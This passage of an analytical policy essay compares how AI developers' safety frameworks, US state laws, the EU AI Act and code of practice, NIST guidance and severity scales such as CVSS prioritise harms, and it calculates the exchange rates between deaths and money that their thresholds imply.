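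According to the framework, OpenAI excludes persuasion because it does not fit the criteria for inclusion and because many of its problems need solutions at the level of society. That phrase suggests a broader reason, that persuasion matters less. OpenAI does not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is a likely candidate, since a manipulated election may kill nobody. Measurability is another, because a test that shows a model changing one person's mind reveals little about how it could affect an electorate. To address persuasion, OpenAI now relies on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

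The same risk reappeared a year later in a second OpenAI framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, including the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework lists the EU code's four specified systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of systemic risk uses far lower casualty and dollar figures than the Preparedness Framework does.

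OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of those three risks, with descriptions and examples. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand, because an influence operation shows up in how people use a model.

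That argument is partly convincing, because a single persuasive paragraph looks the same in a legitimate campaign and a covert one, and only the pattern of accounts posting it reveals the covert operation. But the EU code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, and the published framework has none for manipulation. The published framework is a summary, so the version that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

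OpenAI also defines the risk more narrowly than the code does. Its description covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but not the exploitation of people because of their ethnicity or religion, which the code mentions.

Persuasion returned between April 2025 and May 2026 because OpenAI had to cover it to meet the EU code. No change in how harmful it was explains the return. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the later list is, on its own, a safe basis for inferring how much weight OpenAI gives manipulation. Someone who read only the framework would infer a low weight, while someone who read only the list might put manipulation level with chemical weapons.

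### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave to other policies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets the scope of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with a definition instead of a set of criteria. The policy, whose version 3.4 took effect in July, covers "catastrophic risk", which refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The definition includes no figure for deaths or damage. Anthropic writes that it uses the term in its plain meaning, and that separate documents cover laws that set specific thresholds.

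Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage their developers' work, and AI that automates research. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, which are far more harmful than an ordinary data breach or a biased credit model.

Anthropic openly ranks risks. It says the policy is about "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", but adds that other risks are also important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address them. The Usage Policy sets rules for customers, including a ban on using Claude to violate people's privacy.

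The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a similar scope. It sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. These levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and the framework also addresses models that might undermine human control. Google added manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies have similar products and presumably similar evidence, but only Google's framework covers this harm. Google leaves many other harms to its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which, for example, forbids customers to track people without their consent.

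Usage rules can be stricter than safety frameworks in that they set no minimum number of victims. A customer who uses a model to stalk one person breaks the rules, and on paper the company can act on that privacy violation alone.

Companies enforce usage rules and safety frameworks differently, however. When a customer breaks a usage rule, the company can block the request or close the account, but when a model crosses a threshold in a safety framework, the company may have to delay the model or add safeguards for everyone. Usage rules are also poorly suited to harms that no customer intends. An employer may not know that a model marks down applicants with foreign names, and rules for customers cannot limit emissions from the company's own data centres.

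Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 in a way that also affects the weights. Until then, it had committed to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now publishes reports that explain whether it believes a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. It made the change because a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to careless ones.

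Judging that benefits justify risks requires at least a rough exchange rate between the two, which an absolute limit on risk does not. If a model speeds up medical research but makes a biological attack slightly more likely, somebody has to decide how many patients it would have to help to justify the extra risk. The introduction to the policy gives no such rate. It limits the risks to catastrophic ones but does not limit the benefits in the same way, so a million small conveniences could count in a model's favour while a million small privacy losses would not count against it.

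### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI into groups with different duties and places several harms to rights in the top group, prohibited practices. These practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, inferring employees' emotions at work, and scraping the internet for facial images to build recognition databases. Below them are high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. These include AI in medical devices and machinery, as well as systems for hiring and credit scoring. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only transparency duties, and most uses carry no special duties.

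The Act bans software that guesses whether an office worker is bored, but puts AI in medical devices one tier lower, even though a faulty device can kill a patient. Lawmakers could have banned boredom detection because they saw little benefit to lose and no acceptable way to do it at work, even if they didn't think it more harmful. A ban on medical AI, by contrast, would lead to deaths. The ban on emotion detection at work exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons, so one that detects a tired pilot may be lawful. A tier in the Act therefore reflects a combined judgement about harm, benefit and the chance of making the use safe.

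The penalties follow the tiers. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that neglects its duties on systemic risk, including the risk of chemical attack, can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. This again reverses the order of the code's list of risks. However, a company that installs a banned system has usually chosen to do so, while a developer may fail to assess a risk through carelessness, and the law often punishes deliberate violations more heavily than careless ones.

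One of the Act's prohibitions includes a rule for an open conflict between two harms, which is rare in these documents. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, but with authorisation they may use it to search for abduction victims or to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life. They must first consider how serious, probable and extensive the harm would be without the system, and how its use would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Life can therefore override privacy, but only when the threat is concrete. The Act does not state how many passers-by the police may scan to find one abduction victim.

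### NIST's framework and trade-offs

NIST's guidance on generative AI, which lists twelve risks alphabetically, is a companion to NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept (its risk tolerance). That depends on the organisation, the use and the law.

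NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST warns that organisations will usually have to trade some of them off against others. For example, a technique that protects privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which can in turn make its decisions less fair. NIST leaves these decisions to organisations, and asks them to consider the values at stake in their setting and to decide openly and in a way they can justify.

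NIST's framework is only partly neutral about which harms matter most. NIST writes that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent prioritisation and the most thorough management. It also suggests a higher initial priority for systems that are trained on sensitive personal data, or whose outputs affect people, than for systems that deal only with other machines. Physical safety therefore comes first among harms, but NIST does not state by how much.

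Leaving trade-offs to the user lets a hospital and a music service weigh accuracy against privacy differently, as they should. But it also means the public can't see the weights each user chooses. Two companies can both follow the framework while one treats fairness as ten times as important as the other does, and an outsider reading the text can't tell which is which.

### From wording to conduct

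A framework's text is good evidence of what a developer is supposed to do in response to a finding. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon must have safeguards before release, but no result on a bias test triggers that requirement.

However, much of the weighing is implicit in vague qualifiers. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and signatories of the EU code provide "appropriate" resources. A company could satisfy such wording with 50 people working on weapons risks and two on privacy, or with the numbers reversed.

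Companies can also change their rules when the rules start to constrain them. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached that threshold, it paused some training and began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and described stronger safeguards for release. The pause is better evidence of OpenAI's concern about cyberattacks than the framework's wording is, because the company lost time and computing power by pausing. Comparable evidence for privacy or discrimination would be a release that a company delayed, or a training run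 it stopped, because of one of those harms.

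## Exchange rates implied by severity scales and legal thresholds

Most of the texts above rank harms without numbers. A few give a figure for each of two harms and attach the same consequence to both, so dividing one figure by the other gives an exchange rate.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. If the drafters thought these two outcomes were equally bad and counted every victim the same, they treated one death or serious injury as equal to $20 million of damage ($1 billion divided by 50).

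The implied exchange rates may well be unintended, but they are worth calculating because they differ enormously, even within a single document.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

In July 2025, SB 53's threshold was more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. That implies $10 million per person. Lawmakers then halved the number of people to 50 but kept the dollar amount, which doubled the implied value to $20 million. In September, the committee listed 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill. The list omits the change in the number of people, possibly because it widened the bill.

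New York's rate also doubled, from $10 million to $20 million per person. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, and the amended version uses California's figures (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same figures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed that bill in July 2026 and that legislators largely modelled it on the California and New York laws. The three states therefore did not arrive at the $20 million rate independently.

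Some other bills use the older figure of 100 people, including the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* and a separate Illinois proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The Michigan House Fiscal Agency's (2025) summary of the Michigan bill gives the damage threshold as $1.0 million instead of $1 billion, almost certainly by mistake. The error cuts the implied rate from $10 million per person to $10,000. The agency would probably have noticed it if it had been reading the threshold as a price on lives.

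The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4532*, as introduced in March 2026, pairs a $1 million threshold with the death, serious physical injury or mental injury of 25 people. The low figure may be deliberate, because the bill covers anyone who has trained an AI model, not just the largest developers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This implies roughly $100 million per person, though the wording allows anything from $22 million (9,000 people and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 people and $900 billion). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework instead uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because that document reflects the company's own evolving practices.

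| Text | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
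| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Michigan HB 4668 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| Minnesota HF 4532, as introduced | 25 or more dead or injured, including mental injury | At least $1 million | $40,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
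| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | $20 million |

Most of these rates mix deaths with injuries. SB 53's threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death, which few people would do. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, and 50 serious injuries are as bad as $1 billion of damage, then one death is as bad as $200 million of damage. But 50 deaths also meet the threshold, which would make one death as bad as $20 million of damage. Both figures are consistent with the law, so it doesn't imply a single dollar value for a death.

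The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes any loss in the value of equity from its monetary threshold, and California has a similar exclusion. If an AI-run cyberattack destroyed $200 million of equipment and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

Both laws also count harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 500 people, their deaths would not meet the definition.

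### Comparison with the value of a statistical life

American regulators have an explicit exchange rate between money and deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. Other agencies can use it. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, told Department of Homeland Security economists that their department relied on the Transportation guidance, which then supported $12.5 million in 2022 dollars. Official practice is not entirely settled, however. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own guidance on the subject in February 2026.

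At the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, $1 billion of damage equals about 70 deaths. California's threshold of 50 deaths therefore gives lives somewhat more weight against property than the Department does, and the earlier threshold of 100 gave them somewhat less. Both thresholds imply values close to the official figure, but this is weak evidence that lawmakers consulted it, because round numbers of roughly this size will often produce a similar ratio.

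The gap between the two values will also change over time, because the department adjusts its figure for prices and real incomes, while SB 53's definition gives fixed amounts. The department's figure has risen from $9.1 million in 2012, when $1 billion equalled about 110 deaths. If it keeps growing at its average rate since then, about 3.5% a year, it will pass $20 million in about 2035. The law's threshold would then give lives less weight against property than the department does, without anyone having voted for the change.

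OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies a rate well above the department's $14.2 million per death, on any ordinary reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions". The difference matters most for cyberattacks, which mainly cause economic damage. At the department's value, a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage would be as bad as about 3,500 deaths. That many deaths would be severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, but the cyberattack would not, because $50 billion is less than "hundreds of billions". If OpenAI used the department's value and kept its threshold for deaths, assumed here to be 2,000, it would have to lower its threshold for economic damage to about $28 billion.

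A developer could reasonably reply that the value of a statistical life is based on small risks to individuals and was never meant for disasters. Somebody who would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death may think that one attack that kills 3,500 people is much worse than 3,500 separate fatal accidents, because the attack also causes fear and disorder. That would justify a rate above $14.2 million per death, although this reason does not appear in any of these texts.

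### One scale with several prices for a death

Severity scales imply more exchange rates than a single threshold does, because each level treats harms in every category as equally severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the most detailed scales. It reports a Delphi study that asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. To make the answers comparable, the experts were given a rubric with five severity levels and ten columns: injury and death, financial loss, infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, harmful content, discrimination (which the rubric calls "differential treatment"), privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights.

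The research group MIT FutureTech published the full rubric. Each level covers a range of severity, so almost any exchange rate between two harms is possible within it. "Substantial" harm, for instance, includes both a single death and a loss of $100 million. The boundaries between levels are more informative because they show where each harm becomes bad enough for the next level. The table below matches these boundaries for deaths and financial loss.

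| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

(The rubric refers to "casualties" at the "substantial" level. The word can include injured people, but severe injuries without loss of life belong one level lower, so here it presumably means deaths.)

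The implied price of a death falls a hundredfold between the top of "substantial" and the top of "severe", because the scale's death figures rise faster than its financial ones. Within "severe", deaths rise from about 100 to 1 million, a factor of 10,000, while financial loss rises from $100 million to $10 billion, a factor of 100.

The price then jumps tenfold at the boundary with "catastrophic" because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion in the pilot version to $100 billion. They did so because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and because research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. Both are sensible reasons for moving the boundary, but neither concerns how much a death counts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the change also left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic",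 so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

All four rates are far below the American value of a statistical life. At $14.2 million each, a million deaths would equal $14.2 trillion, not $10 billion or $100 billion. The American figure is a poor guide to a worldwide disaster because people in poorer countries can pay much less for safety, but even 1% of it, $142,000, is higher than both rates at the top of the scale.

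Because the rates are low, expensive risks reach the upper levels more easily than deadly ones. A fraud that costs $100 billion is "catastrophic", while an epidemic that kills 900,000 people is only "severe", unless its economic cost raises its rating by a level.

### Privacy, elections and rights on the same scale

In the privacy column, "substantial" harm extends to a breach of identifiable data about 1 million people. The same level extends to 99 deaths or a loss of $100 million, so one death is equivalent to the exposure of about 10,000 people's data, and each person's exposure is equivalent to a loss of $100. One level lower, "minor" harm extends to a breach affecting 1,000 people or a loss of $1 million, which values each person's exposure at $1,000, ten times as much as in the larger breach.

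One could defend that pattern if the millionth victim of a breach suffered less than the first, perhaps because a thief has no time to exploit so many records. But the column doesn't distinguish between a leaked home address and a leaked psychiatric history, and that difference probably matters more than the number of victims.

The columns for rights and democracy mostly describe outcomes in words. "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" are "minor", at the same level as a financial loss of at most $1 million and one level below a $2 million fraud. The "minor" level also includes severe restrictions on the rights of thousands of people. If "thousands" means 5,000, and these restrictions are as bad as the largest "minor" loss, then severely restricting one person's rights is as bad as a $200 loss.

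Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, as an example of the hard judgements that any such rubric involves. Their own rubric implies an answer of between 1 and 99 deaths. They also acknowledge that the anchors at each level "might not be equivalent". They suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million listed beside it, which would make that row wrong by a factor of about 100.

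The differential treatment column has no figures, so its exchange rates cannot be calculated. "Widespread to institutionalized discrimination" counts as "substantial", but an expert has to guess whether this means one large employer or a whole country. Two experts who value fairness equally could choose different levels because they pictured different numbers of victims.

### What a missing column does

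Experts in the study were told to rate each risk at the highest level it reaches in any column, so a harm without a column can never raise a rating and has a weight of zero. A risk that causes only that kind of harm is rated "negligible", the same as a risk that affects nobody.

The rubric gives no weight to animal suffering. If an AI system controlling the ventilation on a group of poultry farms failed, and 5 million hens worth $4 each suffocated, the loss would count only as $20 million of property damage, which is "substantial". Wild birds have no market price, so if 5 million birds of a common species died in the same way, an expert might reasonably call the event minor, reversible environmental damage, which is "negligible". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably undercounts risks to animals.

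One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. The rubric had no column for harm to an AI system, so experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a view of how much the risk matters. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Without that warning, readers could not have told whether the ratings were low because experts had dismissed the harm or because the rubric had no suitable column for it.

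Columns for new categories of harm can be added later. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), the framework the rubric draws on, lets users define their own categories. It comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Repository has added categories to a related scale, used in its *AI Incident Tracker*. The tracker uses a language model to rate reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It began with ten categories and now has three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

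Before that change, a case in which a chatbot deepened someone's delusions without leading to injury or financial loss had no obvious place on the scale. The same case may now rate as serious. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident view* lets users sort incidents by their highest severity score in any category. A new category can raise an incident's highest score but never lower it, so each addition moves some incidents up the list and pushes others down.

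A harm can also go unregistered when the scale has a column for it. On one page of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. This is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because the tracker rates single incidents and, according to its documentation, misses harms that build up across many events. Emissions from data centres build up in this way and seldom produce a reportable incident. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident gets the same score whether environmental damage was ruled out or just not mentioned in the news story.

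### Equal numbers by default

Computer security has a scale that states its numbers openly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams called FIRST maintains, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It divides the damage into three kinds: loss of confidentiality (outsiders can read data), loss of integrity (they can change it) and loss of availability (legitimate users cannot reach it). In version 3.1, from 2019, each kind scores 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The formula then combines the scores for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

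Impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet scores 7.5 out of 10 whether it lets an attacker read everything on the system, change everything or shut the system down. Swapping the scores for any two of these three kinds of loss leaves the overall score unchanged, so their exchange rate is one to one. In a hospital, the three losses might mean leaked records, altered drug doses and a halted emergency department.

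CVSS lets users override the default by multiplying each of the three scores by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, according to how much that kind of loss matters to them. A flaw that exposes all of a hospital's records scores 7.5 by default, 9.3 if the hospital gives confidentiality the highest multiplier, and 5.7 if it chooses the lowest. A company that publishes a score for all users of its software can't know which multipliers they would choose, so it normally publishes the default score, and many users never change it.

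The equal weighting of confidentiality, integrity and availability was a choice, and FIRST has since moved away from it. CVSS version 4.0, from 2023, replaces the formula with groups of flaws that experts ranked. It puts a high loss of both confidentiality and integrity in a worse group than a high loss of availability and only one of the other two.

The formula in version 3.1 also handles several harms at once better than the highest-level rule does. One high loss gives an impact of 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so a second harm adds to the score, though less than the first. But the scale doesn't measure physical injury, so a flaw that could stop an insulin pump scores as a loss of availability, just like one that could stop a music player.

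### Triggers and rankings

The main objection to this arithmetic is that an "either-or" trigger does not imply that its two conditions are equally bad. An airline can charge the same fee for bags heavier than 23 kg or larger than 158 cm without judging a kilogram to be as bad as seven centimetres. It has separate reasons to discourage heavy bags and large ones, and the same fee happens to suit both.

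SB 53 itself supports the objection. If lawmakers had used a rate of $20 million per person, they would have let the two harms add up. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would then count as $1.7 billion of damage, well above the threshold. The law as written does not classify this incident as catastrophic, because it meets neither the casualty threshold nor the damage threshold.

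The law's reporting thresholds are even harder to interpret as value weights. A developer must report a loss of control of a model that causes bodily injury to one person. If the same loss of control only damages property, the harm triggers a report only when it exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds imply a rate of $1 billion per injury, 50 times the rate in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislators are unlikely to value injuries that highly. A more plausible explanation for the gap is that owners can insure property and sue for its loss, so the state has less need to know about property damage.

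This objection holds for the legal thresholds. California's $20 million is not evidence of what its legislators think a life is worth. The same is true of OpenAI's $100 million, since OpenAI uses its definition as a pass-or-fail test. The thresholds still have practical effects, whether or not anyone compared money with lives in setting them. For example, a developer whose model could cause $900 million of damage has no duty under SB 53 to assess that risk.

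This objection is much weaker against severity scales, because people calculate with them. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was. They then numbered the levels from 1 to 5, averaged the results and ranked the risks by mean severity. This calculation treats any two outcomes at the same level as exactly equal, whatever the people who wrote the rubric intended.

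The averaging also treats every step between levels as the same size, and the combined effect can be extreme. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a financial loss of $200 million and no other harm. That loss is "severe", or level 4, so the risk's mean is 4. A second risk has a 50% chance of killing more than a million people (level 5) and a 50% chance of causing only injuries (level 2). Its mean is 3.5, so it ranks below the first, even though it would kill more than 500,000 people on average.

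Real ratings are less lopsided than this, and Saeri and colleagues also report the probability of catastrophic harm separately, which avoids the problem of step size. The problem of exchange rates remains, because a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a 10% chance of a million deaths would produce the same figure.

The study tested the rubric on six experts, who thought aloud while they used it, and adjusted the boundaries in response. It suggests that a Delphi study could establish a consensus on the anchors. Experts rated each risk with and without extra efforts to reduce it, but they didn't give separate probabilities for each column in either case. A reader who sees that a risk is probably "severe" therefore can't tell whether the experts expected it to kill people or to cost a great deal of money. Collecting a separate rating for each column would be a simpler remedy than a Delphi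 study.

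## Who decides the order: the drafting record

The California committee that listed the changes to SB 53 left out the one that doubled the law's implied dollar value of a life, and so gave no reason for it. The EU code's drafters left a much fuller record, publishing three drafts before the final text and explaining many of the changes between them.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the code, dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. Over those eight months, large-scale discrimination went from a risk every signatory would have had to treat as systemic to one a signatory can drop at the first stage.

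### Four harms in four versions

| Harm | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | One of six compulsory risks | One of five compulsory risks | Listed for "potential consideration" | Example to draw on when listing candidate risks |
| Privacy | Example of a further risk that companies may identify | Companies must consider adding it | Listed for "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
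| Environment | Example of a further risk | Companies must consider adding it | Listed for "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
| Democratic processes | Example of a further risk, and part of manipulation | Companies must consider adding them, and part of manipulation | Listed for "potential consideration" only | Example to draw on, and part of manipulation |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed signatories to treating six risks as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters also asked readers which risks to add. In December, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) folded automated AI research into a broader heading, "loss of human oversight", which left five. The Commission's *Third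 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped discrimination, which left the four that the Code still lists.

Privacy and the environment were never compulsory. They came closest in December, when signatories would have committed to considering them as additional systemic risks.

Democratic processes could also be covered under manipulation. In the first two drafts, the description of manipulation mentioned democratic values and gave election interference as an example. The March description dropped both and mentioned large-scale fraud instead. The July description mentioned democracy again.

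The change had a practical consequence for discrimination. The December draft came as close as any version of the code to making companies state how much discrimination is unacceptable. Signatories would have had to define a tier at which the risk of discrimination became unacceptable and explain how they chose it, just as for chemical weapons. Where possible, the tiers would have been on a scale that allowed comparison between companies.

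The order of the compulsory list also kept changing. Loss of control was third of six in November, last in December and March, and second of four in July. Cyber offence came first in every draft but third in the final text. CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels office of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warned after the first draft that companies might read the order as a ranking. It asked the drafters either to put the least speculative risks first or to say that the order was random. The drafters changed the order, but not in the way it had asked, since they had dropped discrimination from the list by March.

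### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave two reasons in March for shortening the list. They wanted to keep only risks tied to what the AI Act calls "high-impact capabilities", which only the most advanced models have. They also thought that some of the risks they had left out were serious but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, and the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms and dominant technology companies.

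The first reason is about what causes discrimination, and the second is about who should deal with it, so neither implies that discrimination is a minor harm.

Discrimination had been a poor fit since December, when the European Commission's second draft set out ten considerations for choosing risks. The first was whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The same draft described discrimination as arising from a model's "propensities", or tendencies. A model can have a tendency to mark down applicants with foreign names without having any advanced capabilities.

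Another of the ten considerations was whether a developer can meaningfully assess the risk. This bears on the second reason, because most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems apply to the businesses that build products from a model or use those products. An employer can see which applicants it rejects, but a developer that sells a model to thousands of businesses cannot, so the employer is better placed to act on that part of the problem. But the December draft also included the example of one model passing the same discriminatory pattern to many products. In that case the developer is better placed to act, because it can correct the pattern once for everybody.

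The third draft also confirms that the drafters adapted the code's reporting deadlines from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, after commenters asked for clearer ones. In March, the ten-day limit covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity", but the final version reserves it for deaths, so a company now has 15 days to report an injury that leaves somebody paralysed.

### An argument about likelihood

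The first objections came while discrimination was still on the compulsory list. CDT Europe called the November draft's priorities "backwards". It argued that little evidence showed AI models made cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction much more likely than existing technology did, whereas researchers had already documented bias in general-purpose models. It also objected to the wording "large-scale illegal discrimination", because a minority may be too small for discrimination against it to count as large-scale, and because courts had yet to settle how equality law applies to these models.

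The first draft called for stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm", which implies that doubt about whether a catastrophe would happen did not justify weaker measures. CDT Europe instead saw that doubt as a reason for a small developer to spend its limited budget elsewhere.

This was mostly a disagreement about probability. Someone who thinks a cyberattack on a power grid is far worse than a biased hiring model could still rank the hiring model first if the attack seems unlikely enough. New evidence can also change the order of two risks without changing anyone's values. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that models added much to the risk of cyberattack, but by September 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

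CDT Europe also asked for "a more explicit, evidence-based weighing of risk probability and risk severity". The second draft, published in December, listed the considerations behind the drafters' choices but not the weight given to each.

### An argument about the law

The objections were much stronger in March. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, objected to "downgrading" fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix.

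Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who represented the Council of the EU; and current and former members of parliament from four political groups. They said they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. They also argued that only the legislature can settle the essential rules of an EU law, so a code of practice cannot narrow them. They wrote that Virkkunen should reject the code if necessary.

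The drafters and the critics both relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The drafters stressed that such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, while the critics stressed that the definition mentions fundamental rights.

The negotiators argued that capabilities help decide which models the rules cover, and that the developer of any covered model must then assess every kind of risk the Act mentions. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) made a similar argument and cited recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act that mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy.

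The drafters' reading fits the definition better. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describe the risk, not the model, and they add almost nothing under the critics' reading. Still, the recital makes it hard to believe that lawmakers meant to exclude discrimination altogether. The most natural way to reconcile the two passages is to count discrimination when it results from advanced capabilities, so the dispute is partly factual.

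CDT cited a study finding that larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even as they understood the dialect better. Its Brussels office had earlier cited research showing that larger models memorise more of their training data, which can include personal details. Both findings come from models that are now several generations old, and they show only that a harm grows with size. A small model that memorises ten people's addresses and a large one that memorises 10,000 both leak personal data, so whether the leak is "specific" to the larger model depends on how strictly one reads the word. Under the final code, it is not enough for a harm to grow with capabilities.

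### Whether other laws fill the gap

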